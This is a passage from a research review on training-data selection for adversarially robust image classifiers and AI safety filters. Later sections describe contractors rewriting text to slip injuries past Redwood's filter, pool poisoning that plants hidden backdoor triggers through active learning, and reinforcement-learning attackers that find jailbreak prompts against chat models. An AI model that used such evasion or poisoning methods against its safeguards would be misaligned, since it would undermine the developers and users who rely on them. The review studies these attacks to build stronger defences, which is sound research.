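| BALD | 98.6 / 56.6 | 82.3 / 25.3 | 74.6 / 35.3 |
| Diversity | 98.6 / 53.8 | 84.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 34.1 |
| DRE | 98.6 / 67.7 | 81.4 / 29.8 | 75.0 / 38.7 |
| All images labelled | 98.7 / 76.2 | 84.0 / 35.9 | 73.1 / 42.7 |

A rule could therefore do well on unaltered images and badly under attack. On SVHN, the diversity rule was 2.7 points ahead of random sampling on unaltered images but 4.5 points behind on attacked ones. Another rule picks the images whose predicted label an attack can change most easily. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on unaltered images to 81.1% but was half a point behind random sampling on attacked ones.

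Guo and colleagues attribute the lower robustness under some selection rules to sampling bias. For each rule, they measured how much the entropies of the selected images differed from those of the whole pool. On SVHN, rules with larger differences tended to produce less robust networks in every round, with an average correlation of −0.65. With only 11 rules to compare, this correlation does not show that the difference caused the lower robustness.

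Their remedy, DRE, keeps the two distributions alike. It divides the pool into intervals of entropy and picks images at random within each, taking

n_j = n × (share of the pool in interval j)

where n is the number of labels to buy. If 60% of the pool falls in the lowest interval, 300 of the next 500 labels come from there.

The paper's largest reported gain in robustness, 24.40 points, is over the weakest selection rule, not over random sampling. It comes from MNIST, a third of the way through the experiment, when DRE scored 56.0% and the weakest rule scored 31.6%. Compared with random sampling, DRE was between 0.4 points worse and 3.8 points better, and its average lead in the final round was 1.6 points.

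Even that lead is surprisingly large, because DRE is very close to random sampling: a random draw of 500 would also take 300 images from the lowest interval on average, give or take about 11. DRE removes only this chance variation, so part of its lead may be noise from having three runs per experiment. When Guo and colleagues separately used the rules to choose images for retraining finished networks, DRE beat random sampling by 8.2 points on one dataset and by less than 2 on the others. Their evidence against biased selection is therefore stronger than their evidence for DRE.

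*Towards Exploring the Limitations of Active Learning* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested the robustness of models trained with active learning but without adversarial training, using two image and three text datasets. Three of the selection rules consistently beat random sampling on accuracy, but none consistently beat it on robustness. On images, networks trained on selected data were usually easier to attack than those trained on the full dataset, with attack success rates up to 23.39 points higher. On text, they were sometimes easier to attack and sometimes harder.

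On images, the choice of training data made a difference mainly under weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack limited to very small perturbations fooled one network 56% of the time after training on all the data, 61% after random sampling and 67% after entropy sampling. A stronger attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every case. Without adversarial training, the choice of images mostly affects how easily a network is fooled, since a strong enough attack can defeat it either way.

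### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Two methods from 2020 keep the labelled set as it is and give more weight to images that the current model handles badly. The first, MART, comes from a team led by Yisen Wang. It adds a penalty for each image when the model's prediction changes under attack, proportional to

(1 − p_y(x)) × KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) and p(x + δ) are the predictions for the original and attacked image, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label for the original. If that probability is 0.9 for one image and 0.3 for another, their weights are 0.1 and 0.7. Training therefore puts the most weight on stable predictions for images where the model gives the correct label a low probability.

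The second method, GAIRAT, weights the adversarial loss itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that a network lacks the capacity to fit every attacked image, so it should concentrate on those near the decision boundary. They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the classifier wrong, up to a maximum of K. The weight is

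w = ½ ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) )

and training then rescales the weights to average 1. The constant λ sets how sharply the method discriminates, and a very large λ brings back equal weights. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that resists for four steps gets a weight of 0.88, one that resists for six gets 0.12, and one that resists for all ten gets 0.00005. Because the distances mean little early on, the weights stay equal for roughly the first third of training.

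GAIRAT seemed to work very well on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, a wide network classified 53.76% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 46.73% when all training examples had equal weight. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about a percentage point.

### Testing GAIRAT with stronger attacks

Two groups re-examined GAIRAT in 2021. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the classifier's output scores by 10 while PGD searched for an attack. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, used AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to raise the score of the strongest wrong label above the correct label's score. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly.

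| Tested by | Attack | Equal weights | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitaj and colleagues (wide network) | PGD, as first reported | 46.73 | 53.76 |
| | PGD with scores × 10 | 52.61 | 43.89 |
| Gao and colleagues (ResNet-18) | PGD | 51.16 | 56.29 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 49.74 | 45.77 |
| | AutoAttack | 48.57 | 32.57 |

On ResNet-18, GAIRAT led by 5 points under PGD but trailed by 16 points under AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one misses. The lowest accuracy measured for each network is therefore the most informative, and by that measure GAIRAT was worse than equal weights in both studies.

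Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient masking, in which training distorts the gradients that an attack relies on without removing the weaknesses. This can happen when a classifier's scores are close together. Suppose the correct label scores 0.3 and two wrong labels score 0.2 and 0. PGD pushes the image towards each wrong label in proportion to its probability, so the push splits 55% to 45% and the image may reach neither label. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves the classifier's answer unchanged but splits the push 88% to 12%, so the attack concentrates on the more likely wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack always aims at the highest-scoring wrong label, which would explain why it also found more failures.

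A longer attack may not expose the problem. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 finer PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's score, because every step followed the same distorted gradients.

Gao and colleagues also found that about four-fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2, so training neglected most of the data. This could be harmful because images that resist PGD may still be vulnerable to another attack. When Gao and colleagues ranked the training images by vulnerability, the 10,000 most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to Carlini–Wagner. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks.

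Gao and colleagues' alternative trains with several attacks and adjusts the weights of each image's attacked versions, but keeps every image in training. On ResNet-18 it scored 53.01% under PGD and 48.60% under AutoAttack. Keeping every image therefore prevented the harm, but the AutoAttack score was almost the same as the 48.57% from equal weights.

Any evaluation of a selection method should therefore include attacks that work differently from the one that guided the selection. *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack for this reason. The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) also screens models for signs of gradient masking. One check compares attacks that use the model's gradients with attacks that do not. If the attacks without gradients do better despite having less information, the gradients are probably misleading.

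### Hard images and overfitting

Adversarial training is particularly prone to overfitting. Late in training, accuracy on attacked test images often falls even as the model improves on its training images. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave all training images equal weight, this accuracy peaked at 51.96% and ended at 46.73%. They thought the network was learning too little from vulnerable images because so many others were already safe.

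Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack during training, then trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or the 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. Robustness on the test set declined during training with random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the overfitting was even worse and adversarial training failed.

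The same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues trained on the whole dataset. The network fitted the easy images first, and its errors on attacked test images began to rise when it started to fit the hard ones. The researchers also proved that a simple linear classifier is less robust when trained on harder examples, and that this gap grows when the attacker may make larger changes.

Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled, much like the unlearnable questions in visual question answering. Bad labels probably don't fully explain the result, because the hardest images still produced a usable classifier when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary training. An attack makes every image harder, so it may turn an already difficult image into one the network can only memorise.

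Hard images improved robustness when Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and gradually added harder ones, but only if they stopped training early. This may also help explain Guo and colleagues' results, since most acquisition functions fill the training set with the images that adversarial training is most likely to overfit.

### Milder attacks and fewer attacks

Friendly adversarial training, which another team led by Jingfeng Zhang proposed in 2020, keeps every image but makes the attacks milder. Standard adversarial training looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. The friendly version looks for the one with the lowest loss that still makes the classifier wrong by a set margin:

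minimise over x′: L(θ, x′, y), where L(θ, x′, y) − min over labels k of L(θ, x′, k) ≥ ρ

The left side of the condition measures how much the classifier prefers its top-scoring label to the correct one, and ρ is the required margin. In practice, PGD stops as soon as it fools the classifier, or a few steps later. If it fools the classifier after three of ten steps, most of the other seven are unnecessary.

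Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacks, with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the friendly network was more accurate on unaltered images (88.18% against 86.62%) and equally robust to 20-step PGD. But when they took each network at its best point in training and attacked every image from five random starts, the friendly network's accuracy was 46.14% and the standard network's was 51.28%. Hitaj and colleagues found no further weakness when they scaled the output scores by 10. Training on milder attacks therefore seems to trade some robustness for accuracy on unaltered images, and testing with a short attack can miss this loss.

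Another way to save computation is to attack only some of the images in each batch and train on the rest unaltered. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) reports that using adversarial training only on the images most prone to attack makes training 2 to 3.5 times faster, with comparable robustness.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of each training batch, favouring images whose correct label scored close to the highest-scoring wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the trained model correctly classified 40.25% of test images under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random and 38.02% when they attacked every image. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a saving of 22%.

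That 10-point lead over random selection is one of the largest in this literature, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack in describing their tests but report results only for PGD, the attack they trained against, and their rule favours the same kind of image as GAIRAT. Their standard training also scored far below the 51.16% that Gao and colleagues reached with the same type of network, although the two PGD tests were not identical. One encouraging difference from GAIRAT is that the images Ye and colleagues did not attack still counted fully in training.

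Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that scores based on loss, entropy or margin are unsuitable for choosing which images to attack. A classifier can be confident about an image and still change its answer after a small alteration. They prove that such cases can exist, which does not show that they are common. Their own score makes an altered copy x̃ of each image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and measures

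‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

where f(x) stands for the classifier's output scores. A high value means that the output changes a lot relative to the change in the image. Attacking the 20–30% of each batch with the highest values gave robustness comparable to or better than that of other methods, on four datasets. The score is a rough guide, because flipping an image changes it far more than an attacker may, and a single copy tests only one direction of change.

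### What the most robust classifiers train on

The leading classifiers are robust mainly because of more data, better generated images and larger networks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the state-of-the-art recipe as adversarial training on large numbers of images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 1 million to 50 million generated images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. They improved the recipe by training the classifier's internal representations to resemble those of the diffusion model.

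Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much each factor contributes. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. More images reduce only the second term. More realistic images reduce B and also E, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network. With poor images, it was therefore better to spend most of any extra computation on a larger network. For ten times the computation, the fitted curves recommend a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images if the images are poor, but 3.6 and 2.7 times if they are good.

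Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, 3 points more than the previous record. Better planning also let them beat an earlier record holder by one point with the same computation and a network a third of the size.

Neither group credits its gains to choosing hard images. The generators imitate the whole dataset, so their output is closer to a larger random sample than to a targeted one. The attack still searches for the worst change to each image, and that has a much better record than trying to choose which images to train on. But neither study compares hard generated images with random ones, so selection might still help at this scale.

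Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90% however much data is added, and they estimated from a small study that human accuracy would level off there too. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. The classifier is marked wrong on these images even when its answer is reasonable, as a question-answering model can be on badly written questions.

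*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from 2018 to 2024 listed by *RobustBench*. The most robust one correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. On average, the 98 classifiers were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. A team that expects few attacks may find this loss of accuracy too large.

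These results also concern only small changes to pixels. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with visible alterations such as geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an average drop of 3.2 points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on curated data. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on models trained on about 155 times as much web data. The models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation, and curating data for quality is not the same as choosing hard images.

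Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

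## Safety filters for text: finding rare failures

An algorithm can alter almost any photograph so that an image model fails on it, so researchers don't run short of training examples. Harmful text is harder to collect because nearly everything people type into a chatbot is harmless, and teams building filters have to find the exceptions before they can label them.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If one text in 10,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 random texts will find about one harmful text. A selection rule with a 5% hit rate (the share of its picks that are harmful) will find about 500 from the same number of labels. The rule can beat random sampling without picking the most informative harmful texts, because a filter will learn more from almost any 500 than from one.

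A 5% hit rate is hard to reach when only one text in 10,000 is harmful. If a rule flags 90% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones, a million texts will yield 90 harmful texts and about 10,000 false alarms, so the hit rate is below 1%. To reach 5%, the rule could flag only about one harmless text in 600. The pool would also have to be large, since five million texts contain only 500 harmful ones. Scoring that many texts has to take little compute per text, so the scorer is usually the current filter.

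The filter can find only the kinds of harm it can already partly detect, much as the learner in Dasgupta and Hsu's example missed a whole group. If half of the harmful texts use coded language that the filter cannot detect, they score close to zero, and all 500 harmful texts found come from the other half. The hit rate does not reflect the missed texts, because it counts only the texts that people labelled.

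Adding a few random picks will not solve this. Only one text in 20,000 is coded, so a team that used 1,000 of its 10,000 labels on random texts would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one. Random picks still help estimate failure rates, but examples of an unfamiliar harm will usually have to come from people who write them deliberately or from a second detector that works differently.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

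Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how OpenAI built a filter for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. Among the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful and threatening. They chose texts for labelling as follows:

1. They drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the filter.
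2. They picked texts from this sample in three ways. Some were random, some came at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category, and some had scores closest to 0.5.
3. They combined the picks and weighted them to increase variety. A group of texts 100 times as large as another, for example, got only ten times the weight.

Only the picks with scores near 0.5 are uncertainty sampling. The high-scoring picks are texts the filter already classifies as harmful, so selecting them finds rare examples rather than hard ones. The random picks keep part of the training data close to ordinary traffic. The team changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

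The team needed an initial filter before it could score any texts, so it began with public datasets and texts it had prompted the language model GPT-3 to generate. This got around the cold-start problem, at least for the kinds of harm the team thought to request.

Markov and colleagues compared the method with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the researchers scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained. The table shows the share of labelled texts in some of the categories. A text can belong to more than one.

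| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful and threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| None | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

About 40% of the texts that active learning picked were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. If the shares cover all three rounds, random sampling found about two hateful threats in 6,000 labels and active learning found about 40. The ratio of 22 is therefore very uncertain, but there is little doubt that active learning found more.

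After three rounds, the filter trained with active learning also had a larger area under the precision–recall curve in every category. This area summarises how well a filter catches harmful texts without flagging harmless ones. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to ten times in rare categories.

This is one of the clearest wins for targeting, although the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The team ran each version only once. The test set had about 5,500 texts from real traffic, and a random sample of that size would contain about two texts on self-harm and one hateful threat, so either the scores for rare categories depended on very few examples or the test set contained more harmful texts than ordinary traffic does. The team also tested only the whole mixture, so we can't tell how much the uncertain texts contributed beyond the high-scoring ones.

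Collecting harmful texts also led the filter to associate harmless phrases and symbols with hate. Of 21 training examples that contained "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the filter learnt to treat the phrase itself as hateful. It also gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. OpenAI staff found some of these mistakes through red-teaming. To correct them, the team wrote harmless and hateful sentences from the same templates.

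Adding 69,000 such examples raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic then raised it to 0.843, and raised the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. Artificial texts filled particular gaps but were a poor substitute for real traffic. Performance got worse when the team added a large amount of artificial text with unchecked labels.

### Redwood's injury filter

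Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used an artificial task to try to make a filter that would almost never fail (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the filter had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. The team wanted a failure that non-experts could easily recognise, so that the difficulty would lie in making the filter reliable.

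The first training set held 166,210 story excerpts with continuations. It was already a targeted sample, because the team had favoured excerpts that were likely to lead to injuries. About 10% of the examples described one, compared with 2.4% in a random sample. The team then collected three kinds of attack data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the filter would miss.
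- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the filter accepted.
- Contractors produced 4,904 examples by rewriting existing texts with a software tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested plausible replacements that would lower it.

People labelled all of these and found many harmless, including about four-fifths of the paraphrases. The team replaced ordinary training examples with attack data one for one, so all the filters it compared were trained on the same number of examples.

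Contractors then attacked the finished filters without knowing which one they faced. With the tool, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the original filter to 26 minutes for the one trained on all the attack data. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The second increase is less certain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times, but both results suggest that finding a failure takes about twice as long after the training.

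The failures may also have become less serious. One researcher rated ten texts that got past each filter, without knowing which filter each text came from. The texts that got past later filters tended to describe injuries less directly. Attacks written against the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training probably created few new weaknesses.

Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. On 100,033 random texts, of which 2,447 described an injury, every filter missed two or three injuries. Accuracy did not measurably improve either, but the test was too small to detect an improvement. If training had halved the true number of misses from two to one, the team would have needed roughly a million labelled texts to be reasonably sure of the difference.

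The team also estimated how often an injury would get past the filter if the language model kept generating continuations until the filter accepted one. The estimates were about 1 in 33,000 for the original filter and 1 in 45,000 for the final one. Both intervals extended down to zero, so the estimates do not show that either filter was better.

These low rates are largely due to a strict threshold. The filters rejected any continuation with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of describing an injury, including about a quarter of harmless ones. The model could write another sentence when one was rejected, so readers judged the stories to be almost as good as before. But a chatbot filter that blocked a quarter of harmless requests would be unusable.

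The comparison also used equal numbers of examples, but their costs were far from equal. At 13 minutes each, the roughly 3,000 rewrites that described an injury would have taken about 660 hours to write, whereas labelling an ordinary excerpt means reading four sentences. Ziegler and colleagues did not test what spending the same money on more ordinary examples would have achieved.

### Redwood's later assessment

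In a September 2022 post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler wrote that the tone of the team's first announcement had been too positive. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced a description of injury, and it had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and the training had not eliminated blatant ones. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to make a graphic description of injury that the filter scored as 0.10% likely to be one.

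Further tests suggested the filter had learnt little from the attack data. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although most described injuries. With only 304 million parameters, the filter may have been too small to learn such indirect examples, which would make them unlearnable in the same sense as the hardest questions in visual question answering.

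Ziegler's post suggests that the filter may have become harder to attack because it learnt to detect signs of text made with the tool and reject such text more readily, without getting any better at recognising injuries. The paper's results don't rule this out, because the final tests used the same kinds of attack as the training.

The post recommends updating the model much more often. The team had updated it only once while collecting the rewrites, and many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The twenty-round language-inference experiment also gave some support to frequent updates. The post's other main recommendation is to reward contractors for blatant failures. The instructions had asked them to push the filter's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, which led them towards descriptions that only just counted as injuries.

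### Borderline texts and disagreement between raters

Redwood's labellers disagreed far more often about adversarial texts than about random ones. When two labellers read the same text, they disagreed 10.2% of the time if it was adversarial and 0.39% of the time if it was random.

Targeted selection tends to produce texts whose harmfulness is disputed, whether a person or a rule does the selecting. A contractor succeeds by writing something that people consider harmful but the filter classifies as safe. As the filter improves, clearly harmful texts stop fooling it, and those that still do are closer to the line between harmful and safe. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors' examples were especially ambiguous when the filter was harder to fool. Uncertainty sampling can also favour disputed texts, because a filter that has learnt to imitate people's judgments will be least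 certain where people disagree.

Some of the attack texts did not describe injuries. At the start of the rewriting work, labellers judged 40% of the submissions injurious and 30% harmless, and were unsure about the rest. After the team gave contractors feedback, labellers judged 70% injurious and 10% harmless. Without separate labellers, the team would have trained its filter on many wrong labels.

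More careful labelling helps but cannot settle every dispute. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss texts on which outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the labelling instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. Borderline texts can therefore improve the instructions as well as the filter. Some disagreements are about policy, such as whether a story that implies a past death should count as injurious, and labels from more people will not resolve them. Redwood chose caution and trained its filter to treat texts marked "unsure" as injurious.

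Rarity also makes labelling errors hard to detect. If 0.04% of texts concern self-harm, an annotator who marks every text harmless will be right 99.96% of the time. Markov and colleagues therefore stopped choosing texts for audits purely at random. In each category, they checked ten texts that annotators had marked harmful and ten that the filter considered probably harmful. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to look for suspicious labels in the other. If more than 30% of a sample of these labels were wrong, people relabelled all the suspicious texts.

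For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), researchers took training and test data from existing safety datasets and relabelled it in two phases, with people settling disputed cases. The researchers still warn that safety filters are especially likely to make mistakes on texts that are ambiguous or depend on context.

### Poisoned examples that attract selection

Active learning usually assumes that nobody has tampered with the pool. The pool for a chatbot's filter is largely text written by its users, so people who want the filter to fail can add to it. Under random sampling, someone who writes 0.5% of the texts supplies about 0.5% of the labelled ones, but a selection rule can give that person much more influence.

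Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with images in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. They altered a small share of the pool, adding a faint hidden pattern to each image and making the current model uncertain about it. Annotators still labelled these images correctly. After training on enough of them, the model learnt to connect the pattern with one class, so an attacker could use the pattern to cause mistakes.

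The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 0.5% of the pool was poisoned and the team labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds. The last column shows how often the final model assigned test images with the hidden pattern to the attacker's chosen class.

| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
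| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Nearly all the selected images entered in the first round. With entropy sampling, they made up about 45% of the first batch but only one in 200 images in the pool. In other settings the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time. Accuracy on normal images did not noticeably change, so an ordinary performance check would have missed the problem.

The attackers in this experiment had full access to the current model, which users of a commercial chatbot normally don't have. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images with a different model, the selection rate and the success rate fell to about the level of random sampling. Uncertainty scores differ between models, as they did in the text-classification experiments, and here that difference protects the team. The team would lose most of this protection if it scored its pool with a publicly available model.

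Nobody in this study attacked a text filter, and hiding a pattern in a sentence may be harder than hiding one in an image. But users might waste a labelling budget without hiding any pattern, by sending large numbers of confusing texts. Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several selection rules or adding randomness, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a single fixed rule. OpenAI's mixture already did some of this, although for other reasons. It would also be sensible to limit how many texts from one account can enter a batch.

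### How developers chose training data in 2025 and 2026

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) reported that Google needed far fewer labels to train its filters for unsafe advertisements when it used active learning to choose a few examples for experts to label. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds for examples near the model's decision boundary, replaced about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. With a 3.25-billion-parameter model, agreement with experts was 55–65% higher. The technology site KOCPC adds that a smaller model only matched its baseline.

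In those tests the reduction was between 220 and 400 times. The figure of 10,000 refers to the largest reductions in production. The selected examples also had expert labels, while the others did not. Training on 450 random examples with expert labels would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of expert labels. That would have been practical because about 5% of the ads were unsafe, so a random 450 would have included about 22 unsafe ads.

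Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on data generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. This approach does not depend on finding harmful texts in a pool, and the team can add a rule for a new danger before any user has tried it. The permitted content gives the filter harmless examples close to the boundary, which helps keep it from refusing too much. However, the data covers only what the rules anticipate, and OpenAI's earlier results suggest that generated texts can differ a good deal from real ones.

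The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also used generated data for training. It added a low-compute classifier that checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger one. This is targeted selection applied to computing time instead of labels, and it has the same weakness, because a harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. The team reduced the risk by setting the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its own red-teaming examples, which gives good protection against known attacks but less assurance about new ones.

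In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to avoid examples that were too hard. They scored labelled prompts by a small classifier's loss, discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, and kept the remaining prompts that were harder than average. They called these prompts "hard but learnable" and used them to train a language model, which then wrote 10,000 new examples for the classifier.

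Training on the new examples raised the classifier's F1 score by 2.0 to 3.5 points on three test sets. On a fourth, ToxicChat, the score fell by 11 points. But the classifier had become better at ranking prompts by risk, so a different threshold might have recovered some of the loss. The experiment had no control group with 10,000 examples chosen another way. The 20% cut-off was a rule of thumb, and some of the discarded prompts may have been rare harms that the small classifier had never seen.

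A second experiment showed why difficulty alone is a bad target. When Ilin and colleagues rewarded the language model only for raising the classifier's loss, it soon began to write safe prompts labelled unsafe and unsafe prompts labelled safe. These examples were hard for the classifier only because their labels were wrong.

*UniGuard* (2026) scored examples from four public safety datasets for clarity and difficulty, then sampled 1,000 across the range of scores to include both clear and difficult cases. This guards against a training set made up only of borderline texts, though the set still depends on what the public datasets contain.

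A search sometimes finds only a few harmful examples. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With between one and ten positive examples, training on thousands of negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Having a language model write variations of the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many variations worsened results. Harmless texts are easy to collect at random, so a team with only a few harmful examples has little reason to discard harmless ones to make the numbers equal.

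A second kind of detector can find harms that the first one misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. Over about four months, these assessments found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful.

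If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 flagged conversations would find about 77 harmful ones at those rates, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. The 78% covers only harms that the stronger classifier recognises, so it excludes any that both detectors miss.

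## Automated red-teaming of chat models

A chat model can also learn to refuse harmful requests without a separate filter. Developers train it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and they often have another language model, the attacker, write the prompts. A good attacker finds failures easily, so the rarity of failures is no longer the main problem. But it tends to keep finding the same few kinds, and a model trained on those may remain vulnerable to others.

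In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the search by repeatedly retraining the chat model under attack. The twenty-round language-inference experiment used much the same approach with human writers.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt, x.
2. The target answers it.
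3. A classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. This probability is the reward, r.
4. Training adjusts the attacker so that prompts with high rewards become more likely.

The objective is

maximise over θ: E[ r(x) ] − β KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref )

Here p_θ is the attacker's distribution over prompts, and p_ref is the distribution of a reference model that writes natural text. The second term penalises the attacker for moving away from the reference, which discourages gibberish that earns a high reward. β sets the size of the penalty.

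The first term measures only the average reward. Suppose prompt A earns 0.9 on average and prompt B, which concerns a different kind of harm, earns 0.8. An attacker that always writes A averages 0.9, while one that alternates between the two averages 0.85. An attacker that only maximises reward will therefore drop B, although the developer needs both.

In theory the penalty prevents this. The best attacker under the full objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

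p_ref(x) exp( r(x) / β )

where r(x) is the prompt's average reward. Yun and colleagues set β to 0.1. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, their weights are e⁹ and e⁸, so out of every 100 times that the attacker writes one of the two, it writes A 73 times and B 27 times.

Real attackers fall short of this ideal because they learn only from prompts they have tried. Once an attacker finds a kind of prompt that works, most of its new prompts are variations on it. Yun and colleagues give example prompts from three earlier methods. The examples from REINFORCE, which only maximises the reward, and from PPO with a novelty bonus were all about computer intrusion. The examples from GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to match the proportions above, were all about finding out where people live.

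The usual measure of diversity is the average distance between prompts in a language model's internal representation. It can miss this problem because differently worded prompts may ask for the same thing. Yun and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts into 11 categories of harm plus a harmless one, and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. This score is 0 if all the prompts fall into one category and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six.

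### Retraining the target during the search

Active Attacks adds three changes to the GFlowNet method:

- At four points in a run of 5,000 steps, the target trains on the successful attacks found so far. The target writes the refusals itself, under an instruction to refuse. Old attacks then earn little reward.
- After each of these updates, the attacker returns to its starting state and its store of past prompts is emptied, so that it does not keep repeating what used to work.
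- The final model trains on prompts that represent all the rounds. Using only the last target in the sequence might favour the most recent attacks.

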